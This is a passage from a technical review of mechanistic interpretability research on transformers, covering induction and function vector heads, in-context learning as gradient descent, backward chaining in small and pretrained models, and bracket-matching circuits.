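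To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt ran each model on prompts with ten examples of a task and averaged each head's output. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. A head's function vector score is how much this moves the model back toward the correct answer. They measured induction scores on repeated random sequences, as Olsson and colleagues had. They computed both scores for twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

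The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score were mostly different heads. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. But in most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked just as high on function vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that contribute to function vectors, and either loss could cause a drop in accuracy.

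To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt spared any heads in the top 2% for function vectors when they removed induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average across tasks and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks that they had not used to identify the heads.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, as in earlier work. Most of this damage disappeared with exclusion. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it a great deal.

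The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, but the difference grew as models got larger. A researcher who studied only small models would have had no reason to expect this. The cause of the trend is unclear, because function vector scores did not rise steadily with size and were very low in Llama 2.

How in-context learning was measured mattered even more. When Yin and Steinhardt used the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the order reversed in models above 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads now did more harm than removing function vector heads, though the difference was smaller in the larger models. So part of the original claim holds on the original measure, but its extension to learning a task from examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning, did not hold up.

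The exclusion design leaves heads that do both jobs intact, so it shows only that a large model can learn in context without heads that do little besides induction. The remaining heads may still use matching and copying. Induction may also matter for how the model learns during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of them had started out with high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

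The task also matters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used synthetic token sequences instead of language tasks. Removing all induction heads reduced pretrained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy and badly impaired one with 3 billion, while removing random heads had little effect. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's result. A model has probably been trained on many examples of opposites and only has to identify the task, whereas the pattern in an artificial sequence exists only in the prompt.

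The two mechanisms may also be less distinct than their names suggest. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high. It describes a circuit much like the induction circuit, except that it carries forward the function "add one" instead of a token. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers".

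### Gradient descent on the prompt

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) propose in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a transformer can do this while it processes a prompt. The updates apply to a second, much simpler model that exists only implicitly in the activations, while the transformer's own parameters stay fixed.

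Their task was linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden rule $y_i = W_{\text{true}}\,x_i$, then a new input $x_q$, and the transformer must predict the output for $x_q$. Every prompt has a different rule. Most of the experiments used ten pairs per prompt, where each $x_i$ was a list of ten numbers and each $y_i$ was a single number.

Someone solving this by gradient descent would start with a guess $W$ and measure its squared error on the $N$ examples:

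$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the guess by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} (y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

If the first guess is zero, the prediction for the new input after one step is

$$\Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

This has the same form as attention. Each example's output $y_i$ is weighted in proportion to how well its input $x_i$ matches the new input $x_q$, just as an attention head weights each value by how well its key matches the query. The correspondence is exact only for linear attention, which uses the raw matches as weights. Standard attention first applies the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to one.

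Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make a linear attention head carry out this step. Each token consists of an $x$ stacked on its $y$. The key, query and value matrices and the output projection $P$ are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and $W_0$ is the initial guess. The key and query matrices keep the $x$ part of a token and discard the rest, while the value matrix computes the initial guess's error on an example. The head therefore leaves the $x$ part of token $j$ as it is and changes the $y$ part:

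$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} (y_i - W_0 x_i)(x_i \cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

When $W_0$ is zero, the new input's unknown $y$ is initially set to zero, so its lower entry becomes $-\Delta W x_q$. Reversing the sign gives the prediction.

Suppose the rule is $y = 3x$, the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 3. The head multiplies each example input by the new input, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Weighting the example outputs by these products gives 3 × 3 + 6 × 6 = 45. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $N = 2$, the head multiplies this sum by 0.1 and predicts 4.5. One step of gradient descent from zero gives the same prediction, because it moves the estimated slope to 1.5 and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. This is half the correct answer, 9. A second layer that repeats the procedure moves the slope to 2.25 and the prediction to 6.75.

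The construction shows only that such weights exist. But von Oswald and colleagues also trained a linear attention layer on such prompts, starting from random weights, and training produced nearly the same solution. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and weights halfway between the two performed equally well. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer's performance declined along with that of gradient descent. For this one-layer network, these results are as good evidence about mechanism as Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition.

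Trained networks match gradient descent less closely as they become more realistic. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step described them better. In five-layer networks, simply averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked. Agreement was also worse with softmax attention.

Ordinary prompts do not combine input and output in one token either. When the researchers gave $x$ and $y$ separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to merge neighboring tokens in its first layer and perform one gradient descent step in its second. The first layer does much the same job as the first head in the induction circuit, and the paper suggests that induction heads may be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

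The paper's formal hypothesis covers transformers trained on "auto-regressive tasks", in which the model predicts the next item in a sequence, as language models do. But the text, unlike the title, restricts the findings to small transformers and simple regression problems and says they are expected to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

### The objection from pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, *some* transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do this. They accept that the constructions support the first hypothesis but argue that the constructions offer little support for the second.

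Their main objection is that von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only on prompts made of regression examples, then tested them on more of the same. A language model acquires in-context learning by training on natural text, which is not a series of worked examples from one family of tasks.

The constructed weights also contain far more zeros than real ones, but this comparison is less informative than it looks because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. At the scale of LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the coordinates in which a transformer represents its activations, and its weights along with them, without changing its behavior. A rotated version of the construction would perform the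 same gradient step with hardly any zeros.

A better objection is that the factor $\eta/N$ fixes the number of examples in advance. That is harmless if every prompt has ten examples, but people also give language models one, five or none, and with none the factor is infinite. Shen and colleagues also found that during part of GPT-J's training, its ability to classify news stories from examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing. An account of pretrained models would therefore have to hold for many sets of weights.

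They then compared how sensitive each process is to the order of the examples. A gradient step computed over all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's output. In LLaMA-7B, order affected in-context learning considerably more than it affected training methods that are themselves somewhat sensitive to order. This is good evidence against exact equivalence, but a model could still perform an approximate gradient step along with other computations that depend on position.

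In the most direct test, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from each of four text-classification datasets. In one condition, the examples were in the prompt. In the other, they trained the model on the same examples by gradient descent, then tested it without the examples in the prompt. They trained either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, because von Oswald and colleagues had located the implicit model there. They compared the two conditions on accuracy, the ten most probable next tokens, and the probabilities of the tokens that appeared in both top-ten lists.

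In-context learning and gradient descent differed on all three measures. The prompted model's top tokens were more similar across two orderings of the examples than they were to the trained model's. In-context learning was also more accurate in most cases. After training on eight news stories, the model classified 42% of new ones correctly. It needed 512 stories to reach 69%, which is comparable to its accuracy with in-context learning from a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model recognizes a task it already knows, which fits well with function vectors.

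These results are strong evidence against the idea that examples in a prompt act like ordinary training on the whole model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, because its implicit model could be in any subset of the parameters. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every subset, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

Dai and colleagues supported the stronger idea in 2023, reporting that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal activity much as training on them does. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a model of 1.3 billion parameters and added an untrained network as a control. The untrained network should score lower because it cannot learn from examples. On similarity of attention outputs, where 1 means that prompting and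 training push the activations in the same direction, it equaled or beat the trained model on four of five datasets, scoring 0.09 against 0.05 on one of them. On a second measure, based on attention weights, the trained model was ahead on three of the five, so the control undermines the first kind of evidence more than the second.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural mismatch between in-context learning and gradient descent. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the change to a layer also depends on later layers. Gradient descent modified to remove this dependence resembled in-context learning more closely, but the average similarity of attention outputs rose only from 0.10 to 0.17.

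*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a reply to Shen and colleagues, though it appeared a month before their paper. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that the training in their earlier work had "forced" in-context learning to appear, so they trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. They report that these networks also developed a gradient-based procedure, in which early layers combine successive elements and later layers use them to fit a model of the sequence. This answers the complaint about the training objective but not the one about natural data, since simple mathematical systems generated all the sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their explanation to "the settings we have considered".

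Later theoretical work has mostly specified the conditions under which such results hold. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform a gradient step if the starting points of its training sequences satisfy a certain assumption, and that recovering the true rule requires a stronger assumption. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct attention weights for prompts in which each example comes with a score. They state that the correspondence with policy gradient is exact only under simplifying conditions, and they separately measure how closely real language models follow it.

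### Why only one account could be revised

Both explanations began with a nearly complete description of a tiny network, but only the first came with a test that works on other models. The test is to feed a language model a repeated random sequence, see which heads attend to the right token, and remove them. Researchers used it to establish that large models contain induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt used it to show that these heads matter less for few-shot learning than many had believed.

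The gradient descent account has no comparable test. It specifies weights for a particular arrangement of tokens, and nobody knows where in a language model the implicit regression model would be. Shen and colleagues had to guess, so their negative results don't rule out that it is somewhere else. The burden of proof is still on the account's supporters, because the demonstrations of a gradient step come from networks trained on synthetic data, and the best-known evidence from a pretrained language model did not clearly distinguish that model from an untrained one.

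## Tree search and logical deduction in small transformers

Backward chaining is a way to prove a conclusion by starting from it, finding a rule that leads to it, and then checking what that rule requires. A small transformer trained to find paths through trees learned a version of this method that researchers could follow layer by layer. On short logic problems, pretrained language models also go from the question to the relevant rule and then to the facts. So far, the evidence shows that the steps come in a similar order, but not that the mechanism is the same.

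### Climbing a tree, one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer from scratch to find paths in trees of 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The prompt listed the tree's edges (parent-child pairs), then the goal, which was always a leaf (a node without children), and finally the root. The model had to output the path from the root to the goal. It had 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

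The hard part is choosing the right branch at a fork, because the model must name the next node without writing any intermediate steps. Searching up from the goal avoids this choice because each node has only one parent, while searching down from the root may involve two options at every node.

In a small tree with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→H and F→G, the root is A and the goal is G, so the model should output C and not B. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent to its child's position, which then holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The later layers then trace the path from the goal up toward the root.

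| Layer | What the head does at the last position | Chain so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | copies the goal | G |
| 2 | finds the edge that ends in G and copies F | F→G |
| 3 | finds the edge that ends in F and copies C | C→F→G |
| 4 | finds the edge that ends in C and copies A | A→C→F→G |

The chain has now reached the root, and the node after A is C. After writing C, the model climbs from the goal again to choose between F and H.

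Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. They are induction heads in reverse, in that when B reappears after the sequence A B, a deduction head retrieves A. The first layer only prepares the edges, so a model with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$ of them, or five for this model.

The best evidence for this account comes from causal scrubbing, a test that, unlike ordinary activation patching, also checks what an activation represents. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, its output on one tree should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. The researchers made such swaps for every head, and the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

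### Paths longer than five edges

For longer paths, the model also climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel. It uses positions that hold no other information it needs, such as commas, and starts before processing the goal. If one of these positions holds A→E→B and the last position holds B→C→G, the model can join the two pieces and move up several edges at once. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these positions with those from other trees, predictions did not change for paths of up to four edges, barely changed at five, and changed considerably for longer paths.

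As a fallback, the model's last two heads also raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, which steers the model away from dead ends. This is a good heuristic when the path is long, because a 16-node tree then has few nodes left for side branches, and a wrong turn usually leads straight to a leaf. It would be much less useful in a larger tree with several long branches.

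The evidence supports the claim that a transformer can learn a real deductive procedure. Brinkmann and colleagues say that it does not show that transformers have general reasoning abilities, and that "it remains unclear whether large language models trained on natural language use similar mechanisms". They still expect their findings to offer "valuable insights into the broader operating principles of transformers". They trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

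The limit of five edges applies to a single prediction. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) theoretically studies the same task in one-layer transformers that can write out their steps. These models write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, so they use longer output instead of more layers. Small models that write out their steps can also work forward. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) describes one that writes a rule ending in B, then uses an induction-like head to find a rule that starts with B.

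### Two samples of the same logic problems

Brinkmann and colleagues generated their test trees the same way as their training trees. An earlier study of logic problems had shown the limits of this kind of test, so the 99.7% accuracy would be much weaker evidence without the causal scrubbing.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on a set of logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("If smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil"), and the model must decide whether the query follows. The problems use between 5 and 30 adjectives and need up to six steps of deduction. The researchers first proved that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that each layer after the first applies the rules once to everything proved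 so far. This method, called forward chaining, works from the facts toward the query. The hand-built model solved every problem of up to ten steps.

They then generated training problems in two ways. In rule-priority sampling, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out which adjectives were true. In label-priority sampling, they first decided at random which adjectives would be true and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and a model that had learned to deduce would do equally well on both.

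BERT did not generalize reliably between rule-priority and label-priority problems. After training on rule-priority problems, it got 95.5% of new six-step rule-priority problems right but only 57.3% of six-step label-priority ones, where chance is 50%. After training on label-priority problems, it scored at least 99% on new ones at every depth but only 53.0% on two-step rule-priority problems. Training on a mixture produced high scores on both, but accuracy at six steps was only 55.2% when the researchers changed label-priority sampling slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs.

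Cues unrelated to following a proof explain this. The more rules a problem has, the more likely it is that any given adjective can be proved. The answer was "true" for 49.9% of rule-priority problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A model can therefore do well by counting rules if the test set is sampled the same way. Under another sampling method, the relation between the rule count and the answer is different, and the apparent ability disappears.

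Zhang and colleagues confirmed that BERT used this cue by discarding examples until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer (for up to 80 rules). On these balanced problems, the original model's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Training on balanced problems raised accuracy on label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, but the model was still far from reliable because other cues remained. In rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, the answer was "true" 99.1% of the time. Balancing even that one combination would require generating at least 55 times as many problems, so removing every cue is not practical.

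The fallback that Brinkmann and colleagues found relies on a similar cue, the way side branches happen to be distributed in the training trees. In this case, though, they looked inside the model and could distinguish guessing from climbing the tree.

Zhang and colleagues also say that their result naturally extends to other neural models, but this is doubtful. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) reproduced BERT's failure, but SIP-BART, another system in the study, scored almost perfectly on the test sets from all three datasets, whichever dataset it was trained on. Cues in the data make it easy for a model to learn the wrong thing, but whether it does so also depends on the model itself and on what it is trained to produce.

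### When the training data make search learnable

The way training problems are sampled can also make an architecture look unable to search when it can learn to. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on a path through a directed graph, in which a node can have several parents. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly drawn graphs nearly always have a lookahead of one or two. A six-layer model trained on 883 million such problems did badly at a lookahead of five, even though its training data contained some examples that hard. When trained on a balanced set, in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple cues did not help, the same architecture scored almost perfectly on every kind of graph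 tested.

At each node's position, the successful model kept a set of the nodes reachable from there, and each layer merged these sets instead of climbing one edge. If A's set includes B and B's set includes C, one merge adds C to A's set. The sets can double in size at every layer, so the search can reach much further than Brinkmann's deduction heads can. Brinkmann's model joins pieces of long paths in a similar way, but here merging is the main method. As with the clock and the pizza, two small transformers with similar tasks and near-perfect scores had learned different algorithms.

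Saparov and colleagues found that fewer training runs succeeded as they increased the maximum size of the graphs. Larger models did not reliably need less training, and having the models write out the search step by step did not remove the difficulty. They infer that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training, though they concede that *much* larger models or a different training procedure might. They got similar results when they rewrote the problems as English sentences about imaginary creatures, but the models were still small and trained from scratch, so the English wording doesn't bring the experiment much closer to testing a pretrained language model.

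Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested the effect of scale. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a center. The model must name the first node on the branch that ends in the goal. They trained each model on only one depth so that it couldn't learn easy cases first. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve graphs of depth three but not four. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, after training on the task, reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in the prompt, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Pretrained models handled many more branches than the small transformer, but they gained little depth for their size.

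This supports Saparov's pessimism about scale, but only for answers given without written steps. Models that learned to write out the path back from the goal solved graphs of depth 20 after 20 training updates. That task was easier than Saparov's, because each step back in a star graph has only one option. The depth limit is not a fixed property of transformers. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B also solved deeper graphs than they were trained on. The best models reached a depth of eight, although training directly on that depth had failed.

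### Logic circuits in pretrained models

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for circuits in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, none of which had been trained on the task. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks about C. After a few worked examples in the prompt, the model writes a short proof that begins "A is true". To choose that first letter, it has to find the relevant rule and then the relevant fact. The models wrote correct proofs 70% to 86% of the time, but the two smaller ones were tested on an easier version that used only "or".

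The researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first letter from A to D, and found four groups of attention heads whose activations carried the change. In Gemma-2-9B, the first group finds the rule that concludes with the queried letter, and a typical head in this group puts over 85% of its attention on that rule. The second group moves this information to the end of the prompt, the third attends to the relevant fact, and the fourth selects the letter to write. When the researchers let only these 13 heads respond to the actual question and fixed all the others to their activations for the altered one, the model kept 94% of its preference for the right letter. When they left out any one group, the preference vanished or reversed.

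Hong and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on a slightly longer version of the problem. It was always right, but it worked differently. Its second layer signalled which of the two chains of rules the question was about. Subtracting that signal made the model give the first letter for the wrong chain. For the simpler chain, a probe could already read the answer from the second layer more than 97% of the time. The small models had led the researchers to expect that they would not find separate components in the large ones, but they did. The larger models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question, and then different heads handle different steps.

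More recent work suggests that the details vary. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how truth values move from the facts to the variables that need them. This transfer is clear in the middle layers of Qwen3, weaker in Llama-3.1 and negligible in Mistral. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) examines five models while they write out their deductions. The earliest heads in the reasoning check which rules have their conditions met, and others then select a rule, which is closer to forward chaining. The direction a model works in may depend on whether it is finding a proof's first line or extending a proof it has begun.

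### Two-hop questions

In the problems above, the prompt contains everything the model needs. Researchers have also studied questions that require two facts from the model's training, such as "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" The model must get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, who is called the bridge entity in this question, and from him to Yoko Ono.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) reports that mentioning a bridge entity indirectly, as this question does, increased the model's internal recall of it in about 70% of cases. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), the first hop happens in early layers and the second in later ones. This seems similar to Brinkmann's model, which also performs successive steps in successive layers, except that here the steps run forward from the subject to the answer.

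The pattern does not hold on longer questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, inserted activations from GPT-J and Llama3-8B into a separate prompt to see which names the model would then produce. On two-hop questions, the order was as expected. On four-hop questions in Llama3-8B, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's position only at layer 5.6. This should not happen if each hop needs the result of the previous one. Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many associated facts at once and later selects among them. However, the model may not use all the information that can be read from its activations, so the result is stronger evidence against a strict hop-by-hop account than for their alternative.

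Two-hop recall is also unreliable. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, discuss why language models often cannot combine two separately learned facts unless they write out the intermediate step. They suspect the first lookup produces the bridge entity in a form suited to output rather than to a second lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise attributes failures on the second hop to a mismatch between layers. In the pretraining runs in *Physics of Language Models*, even the largest models did barely better than guessing on a simple two-hop question about birth years, and they lost most of that small advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

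### Symbols the model has never seen

A general deductive procedure should work whatever the symbols are called. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers from scratch on rule-priority logic problems, with each deduction written out. The models did well with familiar symbols but failed with tokens that had never appeared in training.

Part of the cause is that training teaches a model never to output those tokens. Lazić and colleagues found another. A transformer has an output vector for each token, which determines that token's logit. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the vectors of two tokens that never occur in training. After one step of gradient descent, the new vectors $W_i'$ and $W_j'$ satisfy

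$$\lVert W_i' - W_j' \rVert \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,\lVert W_i - W_j \rVert$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, $r$ a limit on the size of the final activations, and $p$ the highest probability that the model gives to either token on the training data. As the model learns not to predict these tokens, $p$ approaches zero. The factor in brackets then falls below one, and the two vectors move closer together at every step. Eventually the model can hardly distinguish "if U1 then U2" from "if U2 then U1".

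The effects of two remedies fit this explanation. Adding an attention component that copies symbols directly from the prompt helped when only one symbol was new and the training symbols were varied enough, but not when all the symbols were new. Keeping the vectors fixed at their random starting values, which are easy to tell apart, let the models handle entirely new symbols. The original failure therefore came largely from how the models represented symbols, and it does not prove that they had not learned to deduce.

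The collapse also appears in pretrained models. The Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. In the one-billion-parameter version, the vectors of these tokens have an average similarity of 0.78 (where 1 means the same direction), compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion version, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but needed about 5,000 with the unused tokens. These results concern only unused tokens, so they give no reason to expect trouble with a variable called A.

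### How close language models come to backward chaining

None of these studies shows backward chaining in Brinkmann's sense in a pretrained model. That would require showing the same lookup repeated in successive layers, each time starting from the previous layer's result. The circuits that Hong and colleagues found go from the question to a rule to a fact, but they go back through only one rule, and each step has its own specialized heads. Hong and colleagues did not test the large models on longer chains, where a repeated lookup would be necessary. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) studies problems such as inferring that A outranks C when A outranks B and B outranks C. It analyzes mechanisms only in small transformers and describes those in large models as "opaque".

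The star graphs provide the closest match. In the small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch, attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the center when the model had learned to solve graphs with three or more branches, and spread evenly when it had not. The evidence for the large models comes from their mistakes. On graphs slightly deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far along it. Working backward from the goal and stopping too early would produce such errors. Merging sets of reachable nodes, as Saparov's models do, might also produce them, and Xu and colleagues did not examine the large models' attention. They had also trained these models on the task, so even clear evidence of backward chaining would show only that a language model can be taught the method, not that it learned it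 from text.

Causal scrubbing could help settle this, since the Qwen models' weights are public. If a head in one of these models writes the node two steps above the goal, then replacing its output with its output on another graph that has the same node two steps above the goal should leave the answer unchanged.

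## Balanced brackets and explanations that hold only on familiar data

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. "[()]" is balanced, but "([)]" is not. Computer scientists call the set of all balanced strings a Dyck language. Small transformers learn to complete such strings almost perfectly. Researchers can easily generate new strings that differ from the training data in a known way, so they can check whether an explanation that fits a network on familiar data still fits on unfamiliar data. Brinkmann and colleagues did not run this check on their tree-climbing circuit.

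Brackets are a simple model of nesting, which also occurs when one clause or function call contains another. The right closing bracket may depend on an opening bracket much earlier in the string. The standard way to find it is to keep the open brackets on a stack, a list that allows adding and removing items only at the end. Reading "([]{" adds "(" and "[" to the stack, removes "[" at "]", and then adds "{". This leaves "(" and "{", so the only closing bracket allowed next is "}". The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, which is two here.

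A transformer has no stack, but an attention head could replace one by attending to the most recent bracket that is still open. Earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained transformers, and others had proved that a two-layer transformer can work this way.

### Simplified copies of a bracket model

Hundreds of activations are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually simplify them and then explain the simplified version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model with simplified activations still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

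They trained two-layer transformers on bracket strings and kept some structures and depths out of the training data. A string's structure is its order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their types. "([])" and "[()]" have the same structure, while "()[]" has a different one.

The researchers then simplified the trained models in three ways. Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions in which the activations vary most. Clustering replaces each activation with the average of a group of similar ones. One-hot attention makes an attention head put all its weight on the token it already attends to most. They ran each simplified model and counted how often its predictions matched those of the original.

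With only four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on structures from the training data. On new structures, agreement dropped considerably (the paper plots the drop but gives no exact figures), and the original model could handle many strings that the simplified one could not. This is probably because the method chooses which directions to keep based on familiar data, and a direction that hardly varies there may matter a great deal for a new structure.

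Simplifying a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model was correct about 75% of the time, and the simplified version with one-hot attention did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified version would underestimate how often the original fails on deep nesting.

An explanation of how a model works may hold for fewer inputs than the model handles correctly. This hardly matters for modular addition, because researchers can check every possible input. They can't do the same for balanced brackets, because the number of balanced strings is unlimited.

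Friedman and colleagues also tested models that complete computer code. When they simplified one head that behaves much like an induction head, the model agreed with the original 75% of the time on familiar code, but as little as 61% of the time on programming languages that were not in its training data. They suggest that such gaps may be larger on more algorithmic tasks. If so, simplified explanations may be least reliable on new data in the symbolic tasks that researchers choose for their clarity. However, the researchers found no gap in one test on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into sequences of actions.

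### Many attention patterns for one task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined how often trained networks have the stack-like attention pattern. Myopic methods look at one part of a network at a time, such as a single head. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. Every network predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on new strings of this kind.

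Most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack, and they differed greatly between networks. The researchers trained 40 networks from different random starting weights and compared their attention on one string by adding up the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received information about token positions, which is not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns.

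Wen and colleagues also explain mathematically why so many patterns work. They assume that the first layer has labelled each bracket with its type and depth. The second layer then has to ignore pairs that are already closed, because those cannot affect which bracket comes next. For perfect predictions at any length, the contributions of the two brackets in a closed pair must cancel out:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

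Here $s$ is how well a bracket's key matches the current query, so $e^{s}$ is its attention weight before the weights are scaled to sum to one, and $v$ is its value minus the mean. A head can attend twice as strongly to the opening bracket as to the closing one if the closing bracket's value is twice as large and points in the opposite direction. It can also attend equally to every token. Closed pairs then cancel out, leaving only the open brackets, and later neurons can pick out the deepest one. Networks with fixed, equal attention reached more than 99% accuracy.

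The cancellation is also a better guide to performance on new data. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, networks made more mistakes the further they were from exact cancellation, and training them to come closer to it improved their accuracy. The attention weights alone don't reveal this property, because it also depends on the values.

These results are a strong argument against explaining a network from pictures of its attention, but not against studying whole circuits, which Wen and colleagues say their findings do not contradict. The variation was also much smaller, 0.24, in one set of networks where the researchers fixed the first layer to output only type and depth.

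### Closing parentheses in pretrained models

In pretrained language models, the bracket mechanism looks less like a single procedure. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, lines of Python such as "print(str(123", which needs two closing parentheses. The models had to choose between single tokens that represent one, two, three or four closing parentheses. All seven models always chose correctly when the line needed one or two, but none of the four GPT-2 models ever did when it needed four.

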